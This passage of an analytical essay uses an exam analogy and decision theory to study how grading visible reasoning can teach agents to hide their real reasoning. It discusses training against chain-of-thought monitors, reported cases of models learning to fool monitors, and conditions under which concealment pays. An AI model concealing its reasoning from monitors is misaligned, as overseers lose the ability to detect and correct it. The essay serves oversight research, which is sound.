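Abram Demski's *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021) considers this second approach for machines that learn. Demski wants people to be able to tell a system which ways of thinking are good and which are bad. The easiest design adds a separate part to oversee the rest, but then nothing oversees that part, which is as likely to go wrong as the parts below it. This resembles the scratch-paper regress, except that the extra levels belong to the overseer.

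Demski proposes giving feedback on the whole chain of computation without dividing it into levels. This wouldn't be easy even with perfect tools for seeing inside the system, because the system would have to evaluate its own methods of evaluation. Its evaluation of an idea could then depend partly on that idea.

### Hiding without meaning to hide

Marks can spread a habit through a group even if nobody in it is trying to deceive. So the regress argument doesn't depend on a schemer like Tom, who knows what the examiner wants, compares his options and picks the dishonest one.

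Each student in an imagined class has one of the three habits in Tom's table. Some see the answer at a glance and then write out the method they were taught, because they think the space for working is for that, and they have never thought of this as hiding anything. After each test, students copy one another's habits, and a habit spreads in proportion to its total in the table, since students drop what earns little or tires them out. If 10% of the class starts with the glance-and-write-up habit, 51% will have it after six tests and 91% after twelve. The examiner sees more and more students showing the textbook method and may well conclude that her teaching is working.

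*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* has a more drastic thought experiment about human evolution. A robot measures activity in each person's amygdala, a part of the brain involved in anger. Whenever the population passes a million, the robot removes the half with the highest readings. For a while people become calmer. Eventually evolution produces people whose anger comes from another part of the brain. They are as angry as their ancestors but harder for the robot to read. Nobody plans this, and the people involved needn't know that the robot exists.

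In the same story, if the robot does this only once, it leaves a calmer population, because the amygdala was still a good measure of anger when the robot took the readings. Selection works on habits that already exist, and it needs repeated rounds to move the average far. In the classroom example, if no student had started with the glance-and-write-up habit, no number of tests would have spread it.

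A deliberate concealer doesn't need repeated rounds of marking. Tom can stop guessing on the rough sheet as soon as he hears that the examiner will collect it, before she has marked any. An unannounced inspection would catch him once, along with students who had merely picked up a habit, while an announced one would catch only those students. So if suspicious working disappears straight after an announcement, before any marking, the grader has some reason to think somebody is hiding it on purpose.

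Selection can also leave behind working that has no function. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* uses "vestigial reasoning" to mean patterns in a model's chain of thought that once accompanied high reward but serve no purpose for the model. Working can become misleading even when the grader doesn't reward it. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) rewarded only outputs and still got models that wrote about keeping to a word limit and then exceeded it.

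For selection, the premises need a slightly different reading. Independence now means only that some agents in the group produce records that don't match their reasoning, not that an agent can choose to write a false record. Mismatch means those records earn more. The induction then goes through as before, although each step may take many rounds and depends on some agent happening to do its real reasoning at the next level.

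### The rule against training on an inspection method

*The Most Forbidden Technique* (Zvi Mowshowitz, March 2025) presents a modern argument closely related to the regress. It is the source of the warning to train a model only on its output, and never on the technique, T, that developers use to inspect it, such as reading the chain of thought. Developers need T to detect misbehavior, and they may lose that ability if the model learns to defeat T.

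Mowshowitz describes the stages in which this tends to happen. At first the model misbehaves openly and gets caught. With a little training it learns to avoid being caught by behaving better. With much more training it learns to misbehave and fool the monitor, which earns more reward but is harder to learn. The essay responded to OpenAI experiments in which models reached this last stage. In a 2022 passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky had already predicted that training against a detector of bad thoughts would produce partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

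In Tom's exam, following the rule means setting W to zero, so the examiner reads the working but gives no marks for it. Guessing and saying so is then worth 9, faking is worth 6 and the textbook method is worth 1, so Tom has nothing to gain by lying. The examiner learns that he guesses, but he doesn't use the textbook method, since nothing now rewards him for it.

The regress argument concludes that adding more graded levels never helps, but it leaves open the possibility of reading a level without grading it. Mowshowitz's rule uses that possibility, which is the main way it differs from a strict regress.

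But it is hard for developers to read a model's chain of thought and never act on it. Mowshowitz quotes a fable by the researcher Davidad, in which Frog puts the chain of thought in a box that training can't reach. Toad points out that there is still selection pressure, and Frog agrees. If developers scrap a model because they disliked its reasoning, they have in effect graded the reasoning. OpenAI's researchers raise a milder version of this worry. When they use the chain of thought to find faulty tasks and fix only those, they may be steering the model towards cheats that the chain of thought doesn't reveal. They had found no evidence of this at the time.

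Tom's exam suggests that some use of T may be safe. He admits to guessing as long as the working is worth less than 3.75 marks, because below that the marks he could gain by faking it aren't worth the effort of writing it up. If the write-up took no effort, he would fake the working for any marks. A grader who wants to act on what she reads therefore needs faking to take effort, and needs to know roughly how much.

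The rule has also been hard to follow for practical reasons. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers, all else equal, avoid training chains of thought to "look nice". Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that technical errors at Anthropic exposed the chains of thought of several Claude models to the training signal, and that one error went unnoticed for a long time.

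The rule comes closest to a true regress when developers try to repair a spoiled T. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, warned against training on a static monitor. Mowshowitz replies that a monitor that changes during training should have essentially the same effect. Training on each new version rewards the model for getting around it.

A grader can escape this by keeping some inspection methods out of training. A commenter on Neel Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* compares them to a held-out test set, the data that developers save for checking a model after training. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* likewise allows training on any measure as long as some measures uncorrelated with it remain for checking. A commenter there adds that the real problem starts when developers have trained on all their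 reliable methods.

The grader also has a limited supply of independent methods, because she can no longer trust a method once she trains on it. Meanwhile, each level she grades leaves the agent with one fewer place to hide. A strict regress depends on the agent never running out of hiding places and doesn't account for the grader's limit, but in practice it matters a great deal which supply runs out first.

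Some critics doubt that the rule should treat outputs as a special case. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) reports Nanda's argument that all training rewards some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and that there is no fundamental reason why training on behaviour should be fine but training on a model's internal workings forbidden. John Wentworth starts from the same observation but concludes that the rule is too lenient, because training on outputs already rewards bad behaviour that looks good. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* gives this view some support by identifying two ways in which training on outputs alone can make a model's written reasoning look safer than it is.

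This dispute is hard to settle by principle because a version of mismatch holds even at level 0, where an answer can earn marks for looking right. But a grader has to grade something, and the answer is at least something she wanted for its own sake. That is a practical reason to grade the answer and none of the levels above it.

Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) accepts the rule for language models but describes two exceptions, in each of which a premise fails. In one, training on T would be safe if T were so good that no bad thoughts could go undetected, because the room premise would then fail. Byrnes considers this unlikely.

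The other exception comes from the human brain. People feel pleasure or distress when they merely believe that a faraway friend is happy or suffering, so something in the brain rewards them based on what they think. On Byrnes's account, those rewards change what the person wants, but a separate process updates what the person believes, so the rewards don't directly reshape the beliefs that trigger them. Independence fails because the agent can't simply rewrite what its grader reads. Byrnes allows that this protection is partial. The rewards won't directly create a plan that escapes the reading, but they will strengthen one that turns up by chance.

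## Comparison with the regress of deciding how to decide

Guessing openly, using the textbook method and faking it would each have required effort from Tom. Comparing them also took effort, which his table of totals left out. He could have asked whether the comparison was worth making, and then whether that question was worth asking. Economists were already discussing this regress in the 1970s. Like the scratch-paper regress, it adds one level at a time and seems never to stop. Decision theorists have proposed several ways to stop it, but only some of them help an examiner.

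### Why thinking about thinking seems endless

The statistician Leonard Savage described the underlying problem in 1967. Standard decision theory assumes that people act on everything that follows from what they know. The digits of pi follow from its definition, so anyone who bets on a remote digit is supposed to compute it first, even if that costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the effort of thinking without creating a paradox.

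The natural repair is to treat thinking as another choice. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) uses the example of saving for retirement. The basic problem, D0, is how much to save this year. You can deliberate before you decide, and some ways of deliberating take longer than others, so a fuller problem, D1, includes them as options. You can also think about which way of deliberating to use, which gives D2, and so on. If the time and effort that thinking takes are a reason to expect imperfect choices at D0, they are also a reason to expect them at D1 and D2. Philosophers have questioned whether this is really a difficulty, as in *Deciding How to Decide: Is There a Regress Problem?* (Smith, 1991).

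Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, gives a case in which the levels never settle, adapted from a model he published with Bernard Walliser in 1988. A firm chooses its output according to the wage it pays. Suppose it is a bakery that does best with 100 loaves when wages are low and 60 when they are high. It pays programmers to work out its rule for choosing, and rules with more distinct decisions cost more.

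At level 1 the bakery ignores the programmers' bill and adopts the rule "100 if wages are low, 60 if they are high". At level 2 it counts the bill. "Always bake 100" produces the same loaves for less money when wages are low, and "always bake 60" does the same when they are high, so the bakery switches to whichever of these rules suits the current wage. But somebody still has to check the wage to choose the rule, and the bakery doesn't count that cost until level 3. There it makes the same saving again, and the cost of checking moves up to level 4. Mongin shows that the rules go on changing forever unless the best output was the same at every wage from the start.

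If the two simple rules cost the same, though, the number of loaves never changes. At every level, the bakery bakes 100 loaves when wages are low, and only its method for choosing that number keeps changing. Mongin tests whether the rules settle, and he concludes from cases like this, where they don't, that optimizing can be irrational. A principle ought to give the same advice whether people apply it only to their problem or also to their way of applying it, and optimizing doesn't do so here.

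Mongin argues that the regress is a special objection to optimizing, although an economist might reply that every decision principle leads to one. His counterexample is a cruder routine that optimizes up to some level and above that always keeps the rule from the level below. This routine settles immediately, although it may waste a lot of money. He presents his case as an argument rather than a proof, and it depends on his assumptions about what rules cost.

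### Ryle's regress and what makes a regress vicious

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a similar regress to attack the idea that an act is intelligent only because of the planning that came before it. Planning can itself be stupid or shrewd, so if the idea were right, intelligent planning would need earlier intelligent planning, which would need still earlier planning, and so on. Nobody could ever begin, and Ryle took this to show that the idea was absurd.

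Mongin thinks this is too quick, because many infinite series are harmless. Game theorists often assume that the rules of a game are common knowledge, meaning that every player knows them, knows that every other player knows them, and so on without end. Nobody has to work through these steps one by one, and theorists can define common knowledge without mentioning infinity. Mongin calls a regress of decisions harmless if the recommended decision stays the same after some level, and vicious otherwise. Cath, in *Regarding a Regress*, also rejects Ryle's conclusion, arguing that even the most plausible regress argument of this kind fails.

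Another way to sort regresses is by which members of the series depend on which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two cases. In one, you start with an object, form the set that contains only that object, then the set that contains only that set, and so on forever. Few people object to this, because each set depends on something already there. In the other, Anne borrows a bag of sugar from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on without end. Anne has gained a bag of sugar and nobody has lost one, so the sugar seems to have come from nowhere.

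Some philosophers accept even the sugar case. They say that the next lender explains each person's bag, and that the series isn't meant to explain why there is any sugar at all. But if each lender has to get the bag before passing it on, Anne will wait forever. Ryle's planner will also wait forever if each plan has to be finished before the next can start. The planner needs every earlier plan, whereas the first object in the series of sets doesn't depend on any of the sets built on it.

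### Lipman's levels

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, lets the regress continue and asks whether further levels eventually stop adding anything new. In one example, an agent can take $100 or a gamble that pays $200 if a given 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The agent can read the number, so it has all the information it needs, but it doesn't know whether the number is prime. Lipman represents this by letting the agent treat both answers as possible, even though one is logically impossible, and treats thinking as the process of ruling out impossible answers.

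Suppose the agent gives the number a 30% chance of not being prime. Gambling would then earn $60 on average, which is worse than taking the $100. But if the agent tests the number first, it can gamble only when it is sure to win, and it expects to get

0.3 × $200 + 0.7 × $100 = $130

minus the cost of the test. So the test is worth running if it costs less than $30. The agent may not know what the test will cost, however, and might want to look that up before starting. Lipman builds the levels out of steps like these:

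1. D0 contains the basic actions, here taking the $100 or gambling. S0 is the agent's uncertainty about them.
2. D1 contains every procedure that computes things about S0 and then acts on the results. It includes everything in D0, since acting without computing anything counts as a procedure.
3. These procedures bring new uncertainty, S1, such as how long the test will take or whether the agent's calculator can manage it.
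4. D2 adds procedures that can investigate S1 too, for instance by consulting a book of algorithms. They bring uncertainty of their own, S2, which leads to D3, and so on.

The finite levels D0, D1, D2 and so on don't, in general, contain every option between them. Suppose a procedure computes something about S0, then S1, then S2, and continues up the series for as long as it runs. It isn't in D5, because procedures in D5 can't compute anything about S5 or above, and it is missing from every other finite level for the same reason. Yet an agent whose uncertainty includes all of S0, S1, S2 and the rest could use this procedure. Lipman therefore needs a new level after all the finite ones, then another after that, which mathematicians call continuing the series transfinitely.

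The series eventually stops growing. A procedure can respond only to the results of its computations, and the language in which the agent computes limits how many different results there can be. Lipman also assumes a limit, possibly very large, on how many kinds of uncertainty one computation can draw on. The climbing procedure belonged to no finite level because it could move past each of them in turn. Lipman shows that there is a level too high for any procedure to reach this way. Every procedure available there already belongs to some earlier level, so the next level adds nothing.

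At that point the agent's set of options, D, contains every way of investigating its uncertainty, and its uncertainty, S, covers everything it doesn't know about those options. This is a fixed point, because applying the construction again gives back the same D. Any way of investigating whether choosing from D is the best way to choose is already in D. The agent takes the option that seems best to it, which might be to take the $100 without testing anything. Its perceptions may be badly mistaken, so its rationality is still limited, but it is now consistent to say that it chooses the best decision procedure it can see.

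The finite levels are enough if each computation has finitely many possible results and draws on finitely many kinds of uncertainty, and if the number of steps has a maximum. A deadline would impose such a maximum if every computation took at least some minimum time. Lipman prefers not to rely on this, because many problems have no obvious deadline and usually leave time for one more computation.

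The modeller uses these levels to describe the agent's options completely, and nobody has to think through them to act. The proof shows that a complete description exists but gives no method for finding it, and it takes the agent's first impressions as given. Even at the fixed point, no procedure can settle the agent's uncertainty about that same procedure.

### Stopping sooner

People stop after a few levels, and Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, asks what makes this rational. On Lin's account, you can stop once further thought about how to decide is no longer obviously better than taking one of the available actions. Suppose Ruth has ten minutes left in an exam and two questions to choose from. Spending a minute comparing them may be clearly worthwhile, but spending another on how best to compare them probably isn't, so she can pick one and start writing. She doesn't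 have to show that this is the best possible moment to stop, which could take more time than she has.

The social theorist Jon Elster suggested stopping at some level and settling for a good enough option. Thorstad replies that this method requires further decisions. Someone booking a hotel this way might take the first room under $150 within five miles of a conference, but first they have to choose the price limit, the distance and the order in which to look at hotels. They could deliberate about each of those choices, so the regress seems to continue.

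Thorstad solves this by judging each level separately. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. There is evidence that they sense they might be wrong. But checking every quick answer would take a lot of effort, so a sensible policy for when to check will let some mistakes through. Thorstad concludes that the belief and the shortcut that produced it are irrational, but the policy that allowed the shortcut may be rational.

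If each level has its own standard, nobody needs a single solution that covers them all. Thorstad suggests that people may face only the first few problems, because they can't really make choices at higher levels. Even if someone could, the best response to a twelfth-level problem might be to do nothing about it.

Thorstad criticises theories that count an act as rational whenever it results from the best procedure, including those that use Lipman's fixed point to identify that procedure. Such a theory would have to approve of the 10-cent answer if it came from a good policy. This is a fair objection to using the fixed point to judge acts, but it is weaker against Lipman's own project, which was to find a consistent way to model what limited agents choose.

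### Required levels and available levels

The older regress seems to require infinitely many decisions before anyone can act. People do act, so at least one of the claims that lead to it must be false. The scratch-paper regress doesn't require infinitely many steps. Tom needs only one unmarked place with enough room for his guess, whether or not there is another beyond it, so he can hide the guess and still hand in his paper on time.

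Mongin's test for a harmless regress also gives an odd result here, because it counts the regress as harmless even though Tom's page is false. If Tom guesses in his head from the start, further marking won't change what he does as long as the examiner can't read his mind, so the series has converged, which is all Mongin's definition requires. A bakery that ends up baking the right number of loaves has what it wanted, even if it keeps changing its rule. But the examiner wanted to know how Tom got his answer, and she always sees the same textbook method.

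Lin's reason for stopping applies only partly to the examiner. If reading the rough sheets would take her a weekend and change hardly any marks, she can reasonably stop at the page, but that gives her no reason to believe what it says. Ruth's plan is no worse because she stops deliberating, and she will suffer if it is bad. Tom, however, knows where the examiner stops, writes the page to suit her, and gains if she believes it. The contrast is less sharp for someone who has already made up their mind and is deliberating only to feel better about the decision. Their deliberation is also partly a performance, and they have some reason to distrust it.

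Lipman's fixed point helps her even less. A complete description of Tom's options would include every place where he could think, but knowing that it exists doesn't let her read any of those places. If anything, Lipman's result strengthens the scratch-paper argument, which assumes that Tom picks the option with the highest total even though thinking takes effort. If the older regress had no solution, that assumption might not make sense. Lipman shows that it does make sense, provided "highest" means highest as Tom sees it. If Tom overestimates the trouble of faking, he will stay honest, so an examiner can sometimes protect herself by making concealment look harder than it is.

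Thorstad's separation of levels describes Tom well. His answer is probably right, his page describes a sound method, he didn't use that method, and his decision to fake it was shrewd. Each of these judgements can be true without the others. But psychologists could separate the levels in the bat-and-ball puzzle because they had independent measures of whether people sensed a mistake, while the examiner has only the page. Thorstad's view gives her another reason for caution, since it implies that a good result at one level can come from bad reasoning at the level behind it.

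Ryle's argument raises a different problem for her. If he was right that people can act intelligently without planning first, the students who see the answer at a glance may have no earlier steps to report. Something in their brains still produced the answer, but they may be unable to write it down, however honest they are.

How long someone should think depends on how much time and effort more thinking would take and how much it is likely to help. A grader deciding where to stop reading also has to consider whether the last level she reads earns enough marks to make faking it worthwhile.

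The older regress arises because thinking takes time and effort. If it took none, nobody would need to decide how long to think. In the scratch-paper regress, effortless thinking would help the agent, because Tom could then do any calculation in his head and write any page to hide it. Any extra time or effort that hidden thinking requires therefore helps the grader.

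## Bounded agents: when hidden reasoning runs out of room

Tom can't multiply two six-digit numbers in his head, so if the examiner reads every sheet of paper in the room, some of the real work behind a correct answer must be on those sheets. The bounded-agent reply to the regress applies this to any task. Let H be the most computing an agent can do out of the grader's sight during the exam, and let D be the least computing that agent needs to get the right answer reliably. If D is greater than H, some of the real reasoning has to happen where the grader reads.

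The word "reliably" is needed because an agent that runs out of room can still guess. Even if the reply is right, the grader may not understand what she reads, since Tom could do his multiplication in a private shorthand or scatter it among crossed-out sums.

### How good a hidden guess has to be

Tom's 16 marks for hiding a guess, against 11 for either honest option, depended on his being right nine times out of ten. Let *p* be his chance of picking the right shape using only his head. Hiding then earns 10*p* for the answer and 10 for the working, less 3 for the effort of the write-up:

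10*p* + 10 − 3 = 10*p* + 7

This beats 11 only if *p* is above 0.4.

A blind guess among four shapes has a *p* of 0.25, which makes hiding worth 9.5, so Tom would stay honest if he had no eye for area. With only two shapes and the other figures unchanged, a blind guess has a *p* of 0.5 and hiding is worth 12. His best option would then be to toss a coin and write up the textbook method around the result. An examiner who wants honest working should therefore avoid questions with two possible answers.

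Suppose the shapes are so ragged that Tom has to sketch them to judge them well. If he can sketch on an unmarked rough sheet, he is still right nine times out of ten, and hiding is worth 16. Once the examiner marks that sheet too, he has to judge in his head, where his *p* is only 0.3 and hiding is worth 10, so he does better by being honest. The regress ends at the first level where his hidden guess is too poor for hiding to beat honesty, and the examiner never has to see the reasoning in his head.

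This assumes that each further level has no more room than the one before. An exam candidate with a phone in the toilets can skip straight to a level with far more room than his own head. So the examiner also has to be sure that no later level has more room than the earlier ones.

### Memory, steps and the second account

Hidden capacity can run out because the agent can't remember enough, can't get through enough steps, or lacks the resources to invent a false account as well as an answer. A grader can use each of these limits differently.

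Turing (1936), in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, based a theory of computing machines on a person working with pencil and paper. The person has only finitely many states of mind and can take in only so many symbols at once. For example, nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. But Turing pointed out that neither limit seriously restricts what the person can calculate, because writing more down can replace a more complicated state of mind. This helps the examiner, since candidates who are short of memory will move their thinking onto paper without being asked.

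People can remember more by grouping items. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a list of eight words that is hard to remember until you rearrange it into "yellow dog", "red apples", "catching frisbees" and "city park". Strings of random letters are much harder to group. How much of a calculation a candidate can hold in memory therefore depends on how familiar the material is.

Other tasks need little memory but many steps in a fixed order. Suppose Tom has to count the steps it takes to get from 27 to 1, where each step halves the number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd. He has to remember only the current number and the count, but he can't begin the fiftieth step until he has finished the forty-ninth. Unless he knows a shortcut, he has to go through all 111 steps. Twenty friends working beside him wouldn't help him finish sooner, so a deadline limits this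 kind of hidden reasoning however good his memory is. Researchers have tried to measure the same limit in language models.

Composing the false account takes effort too. Kephart and Conitzer, in *Complexity of Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, suggest thinking of the cost of a false report as the effort it takes to be indistinguishable from someone who makes that report truthfully. For Tom this cost was 3. If it were *e* instead, hiding would beat honesty only when

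*p* > (1 + *e*) / 10

At a cost of 6, hiding his guess would be worthwhile only if he were right more than 70% of the time. At 9 or above, it wouldn't be worthwhile even if he were always right.

In the informal regress argument, this cost is zero. In the bluntest version of the bounded-agent reply, it is infinite once the task is big enough. Kephart (2017), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, notes that in practice people can often misreport at a cost between these extremes. For example, a teenager can buy a fake driving licence, and a borrower can use tricks to improve a credit score.

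A grader must also let less depend on displayed reasoning when it is easier to fake. In *Dynamic Test Design*, Cetemen and Dilmé (2026) study an employer who tests a worker on probation. A bad worker can pay to fake good results, so the employer has to limit how intensively she tests to keep faking unprofitable. Tom's examiner faced a similar restriction, because Tom stayed honest only while the working was worth less than 3.75 marks.

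### Games in which thinking has a price

Economists usually calculate what players will do as if thinking used no resources. Halpern and Pass (2014) drop this assumption in *Algorithmic Rationality*. Each player in their games chooses a program instead of a move, and the player's payoff depends on both the program's output and how much time, memory or other resources it uses.

Halpern and Pass open with a one-player game. The player sees a large odd number and must either say whether it is prime or give up. A right answer pays $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and giving up pays $1. If thinking is free, the player should always test the number and answer correctly. In a version with numbers of about a hundred binary digits, any program that runs long enough to test one costs $2. Testing the number and answering correctly then earns nothing overall, so the best program gives up without looking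 at the number.

Guessing is no better. If *q* is the chance of guessing right, a guess earns 2*q* − 1,000(1 − *q*) dollars on average, which beats the safe $1 only if *q* is above 0.999. About 97% of odd numbers this size are not prime, yet always answering "not prime" would lose about $27 per answer on average.

Tom could gain by hiding a much worse guess because his examiner took nothing off for wrong answers. If she deducted 10 marks for each one, he would hide his guess only if *p* was above 0.65. The penalty would make him more honest, but also less likely to learn the textbook method. He makes more mistakes with that method, so it would now earn him only 7 marks, while sketching the shapes openly would earn him 10.

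A small penalty for using memory can also lead players to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets −5. Suppose they play 50 rounds and one player follows "tit for tat", which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. The other player's best reply is to cooperate for 49 rounds and defect in the last, when the first player can no longer retaliate. Defecting then gains 2 points but requires counting rounds, so if the penalty for the memory this takes is more than 2 points, the player does better by cooperating in every round.

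Halpern and Pass suppose that points earned in later rounds are worth less. If each round's points are worth 10% less than those of the round before, defecting in the last round gains only about 0.01 points, valued at the start of the game, and any larger penalty for keeping count of the rounds outweighs that gain. Tit for tat is then the best reply to itself. They suggest testing this explanation by showing players a counter of the remaining rounds to see if they start defecting. Concealment often requires remembering extra information too. If the examiner questions Tom about his page, Tom has to remember the areas he made up, while an honest student can work them out again.

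Penalizing computation can leave rock-paper-scissors without a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no player would gain by changing alone. Normally, each player should pick at random. Halpern and Pass subtract 1 from a player's payoff for using a program that always plays the same move and 2 for using one that randomizes. If your opponent randomizes evenly, a fixed move does just as well and reduces your penalty by 1, so neither of you will keep randomizing. But every fixed move loses to another fixed move, so at least one of you would always gain by switching. Halpern and Pass prove that, in games with finitely many basic programs and kinds of private information, an equilibrium does exist when randomizing adds no penalty.

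The regress argument works without an equilibrium if the mark scheme is fixed, because Tom is then the only player and one of his options is best. Whether an equilibrium exists does matter if the examiner responds to him. Suppose she can't check every page and wants to check some at random. If randomizing takes effort for both of them, the same reasoning applies. She will fall into a pattern, he will learn it, and she will change it, so there may be no stable rate of cheating to predict.

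Halpern and Pass use the effort that thinking takes to explain why professional tennis players switch the direction of their serves too often to be truly random. A server only has to be unpredictable to a receiver who will put limited effort into predicting. Similarly, Tom's page only has to pass the checks that the examiner is willing to make, so the limits on her thinking make up for some of the limits on his.

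### Can a grader buy honest working?

Economists who design auctions, contracts and tests often rely on the revelation principle. According to this principle, if some scheme of rewards gets a certain result while people misreport what they know, another scheme gets the same result with everyone reporting truthfully. In the usual proof, the designer asks people for the truth and promises to act on it as they would have acted themselves. If the principle always held, the examiner would lose nothing by considering only mark schemes that make honest working the best choice.

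Halpern and Pass show that it can fail when communication and thought have a cost. In one version of their example, two players each hold a string of 1,000 binary digits. The strings are either identical or match in at most three places. The players win a prize if they correctly say which, but lose it if they send more than four digits. A go-between can solve this by comparing the first four digits of each string, since two strings that match in at most three places must differ somewhere in those four. A scheme that asks for the whole string can't work, because sending it forfeits the prize.

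Nobody lies in this example. An examiner who asks for every thought may fail in the same way, because there isn't time to write them all down. She might do better to ask for one detail that depends on the method, such as the exact area of the third shape, which Tom would have to calculate.

Kephart's example does involve misrepresentation. Pam sells crates of produce that may be fresh, decent or rotten, and Beth wants every crate that isn't rotten. Pam gains 20 from a sale. With dyes and scents she can make decent produce look fresh for 10, rotten produce look decent for 10, or rotten produce look fresh for 30. If Beth accepts everything that doesn't look rotten, Pam will spend 10 to disguise a rotten crate as decent and still make 10. So Beth should accept only crates that look fresh. Disguising a rotten crate then costs Pam more than she gains from the sale, but she will still spend 10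 to make each decent crate look fresh.

Beth buys exactly the crates she wants, although Pam has disguised every decent one. No rule that makes Pam willing to show her produce as it is can achieve this. Perez‐Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, reach a similar result for tests in general. When candidates can falsify their results at a cost, the best tests set the bar above the real standard and depend on some falsification by candidates who already meet that standard.

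Beth doesn't mind the dye, because she wants good produce and not accurate appearances. The examiner is worse off, because she wants an accurate page. Since the revelation principle fails here, the mark scheme that best separates good candidates from bad ones may make good candidates embellish. She may still be able to get honest working, as she could when Tom had no hidden room and making the working worth slightly more than 10 marks was enough. But she can't assume there is a scheme that gets honest working and also does everything else she wants.

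A weaker form of the principle survives. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) argues that the version the economist Roger Myerson published in 1982 still applies when misreporting is costly. As Kephart describes it, the agent first says what it is, at no cost, and the designer then asks for the same costly display that the agent would have produced anyway. Tom would tell the examiner in confidence that he guesses, and she would ask him to write up the textbook method all the same. His page would be as false as before, even though his confession is true. She also couldn't hold the confession against him, or he would stop making it.

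The earlier scheme that rewarded Tom for stating his confidence accurately has a related weakness. It works only if nothing else depends on what he states. Suppose he is 70% sure, and the examiner also gives a pass worth half a mark to anyone who claims at least 80%. Claiming 80% lowers his expected score under the scheme by 0.01 marks but gains him the half mark. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) proves that, in the family of rules it covers, any use of the reports to select people leads them to misreport. Truthful reports become possible again if approval comes with a deduction, which here would be half a mark for the pass.

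Larson and Sandholm, in *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation*, consider bidders in an auction who have to think hard to find out what an item is worth to them. They recover the full revelation principle only by having bidders hand over their algorithms, their costs of thinking and the problems they face, so that the auctioneer can do all the thinking, which they regard as impractical. They prove that if bidders report only values, no auction whose outcome depends on the bids can always both prevent misleading reports and stop bidders from trying to work out their rivals' values. Exam candidates are similarly distracted when they spend time working out what the examiner likes instead of doing mathematics.

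### A machine that logs every step

A candidate could hand over much more than a page of working. Turing imagined a clerk who does one step of a calculation at each sitting, writes a note explaining how to continue, then leaves and forgets all about it. The calculation sheet and the note together determine the next step, so someone who kept a copy of both after every sitting would have a complete log.

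Tom would find it hard to cheat under these conditions because he has no scratch paper left, even in his head. He would have to write down that he had crossed out the sixes, since he wouldn't remember it at the next sitting. He would also have to leave himself a note such as "now find a line that looks right above 1/4".

The log shows the clerk's steps but still omits the fixed rule that determines them. At each sitting, the clerk looks at the sheet and the note, and the rule determines which step the clerk takes. Turing states this rule separately from the record of the calculation.

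The rule could count as hidden reasoning because it can store reasoning that somebody has already finished. It might include the instruction "if the question is 16/64, write 'divide top and bottom by 16' and then 1/4". The clerk's log would then look like Ruth's even if whoever wrote the rule had reached 1/4 by cancelling the sixes. But Ruth follows some rule too, and nobody would call her page false for leaving it out. If every log had to include the reasoning behind the rule that produced it, that reasoning would need its own log, and so on without end, as in Ryle's regress of planning.

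It seems best to count the rule as hidden reasoning only to the extent that it holds work on the particular question. The rule's size gives some indication of how much such work it holds. A rule with space for a thousand stored answers can't hold separate answers to a million questions. If the examiner picks one of the million at random, the clerk will almost always have to work it out on the log. A rule that could answer them all in that space would have to use some pattern in them, which would make it a method.

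The examiner can also ask to see the rule. Turing showed how to write any machine's rules at the start of a tape so that one universal machine can read and follow them. The only rules not on the tape are then the universal machine's own, which are the same for every candidate and contain nothing about fractions. Turing's design also reserves some squares for "rough work", so a complete log would have to cover those too.

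The examiner can read a clerk's rule and still not know what it will lead to. In the same paper, Turing proved that no machine can take the description of any other machine and always determine whether it will ever print a given symbol. So she can't have a general test for whether a clerk's rule would ever lead to cancelling digits. If the exam has a deadline, she can run the rule on one question to find out, but the result applies only to that question.

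### Reasoning done before the exam

Nadia is a difficult case for the bounded-agent reply because she memorised an answer and a line of working for every fraction in the syllabus. The computation that determined what she wrote took place weeks before the exam, perhaps in somebody else's head, and the examiner collected none of the scratch paper. Her page therefore doesn't record anything she did in the exam room. A student who has learned that 27 takes 111 steps can likewise answer at once.

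Halpern and Pass's prime number game has the same feature. For any particular prime, the best program simply outputs "prime". It runs no test, so the player gets the full $2 with nothing deducted for computation. But to know that this program is the best one, the player must already know that the number is prime.

Preparation helps even when it supplies only part of the answer. Halpern and Pass describe a safe whose combination is a string of 40 binary digits. Trying every combination at one per second would take about 35,000 years, but only about 12 days if the first 20 digits were known. Similarly, a task far too big to hide during an exam may become small enough if the agent worked out half of the answer beforehand.

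So the grader has to count whatever the agent brings with it as hidden capacity. Her best protection is to choose the question after preparation has ended, from a range too large to memorise. Practising some answers can also make others harder to remember. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment in which people learned 20 facts about an imaginary island. Those who then practised ten of them remembered the other ten less well than people who had practised none.

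Much preparation is just learning. Kephart separates studying algebra, which is useful outside the exam, from picking up tricks such as how best to guess when unsure. Ruth has also prepared, but she stored a general method that she still has to apply to each new fraction.

Tom can prepare his false account as well as his answers. If he practises a template for the textbook method until the write-up takes 1 unit instead of 3, he needs a *p* of only 0.2 to make hiding worthwhile. A blind guess among four shapes is right 25% of the time, so it would be worth picking a shape at random and fitting the template to it. Fresh shapes wouldn't stop him, so the examiner would have to vary the kind of working she asks for.

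### A thought that fits in any head

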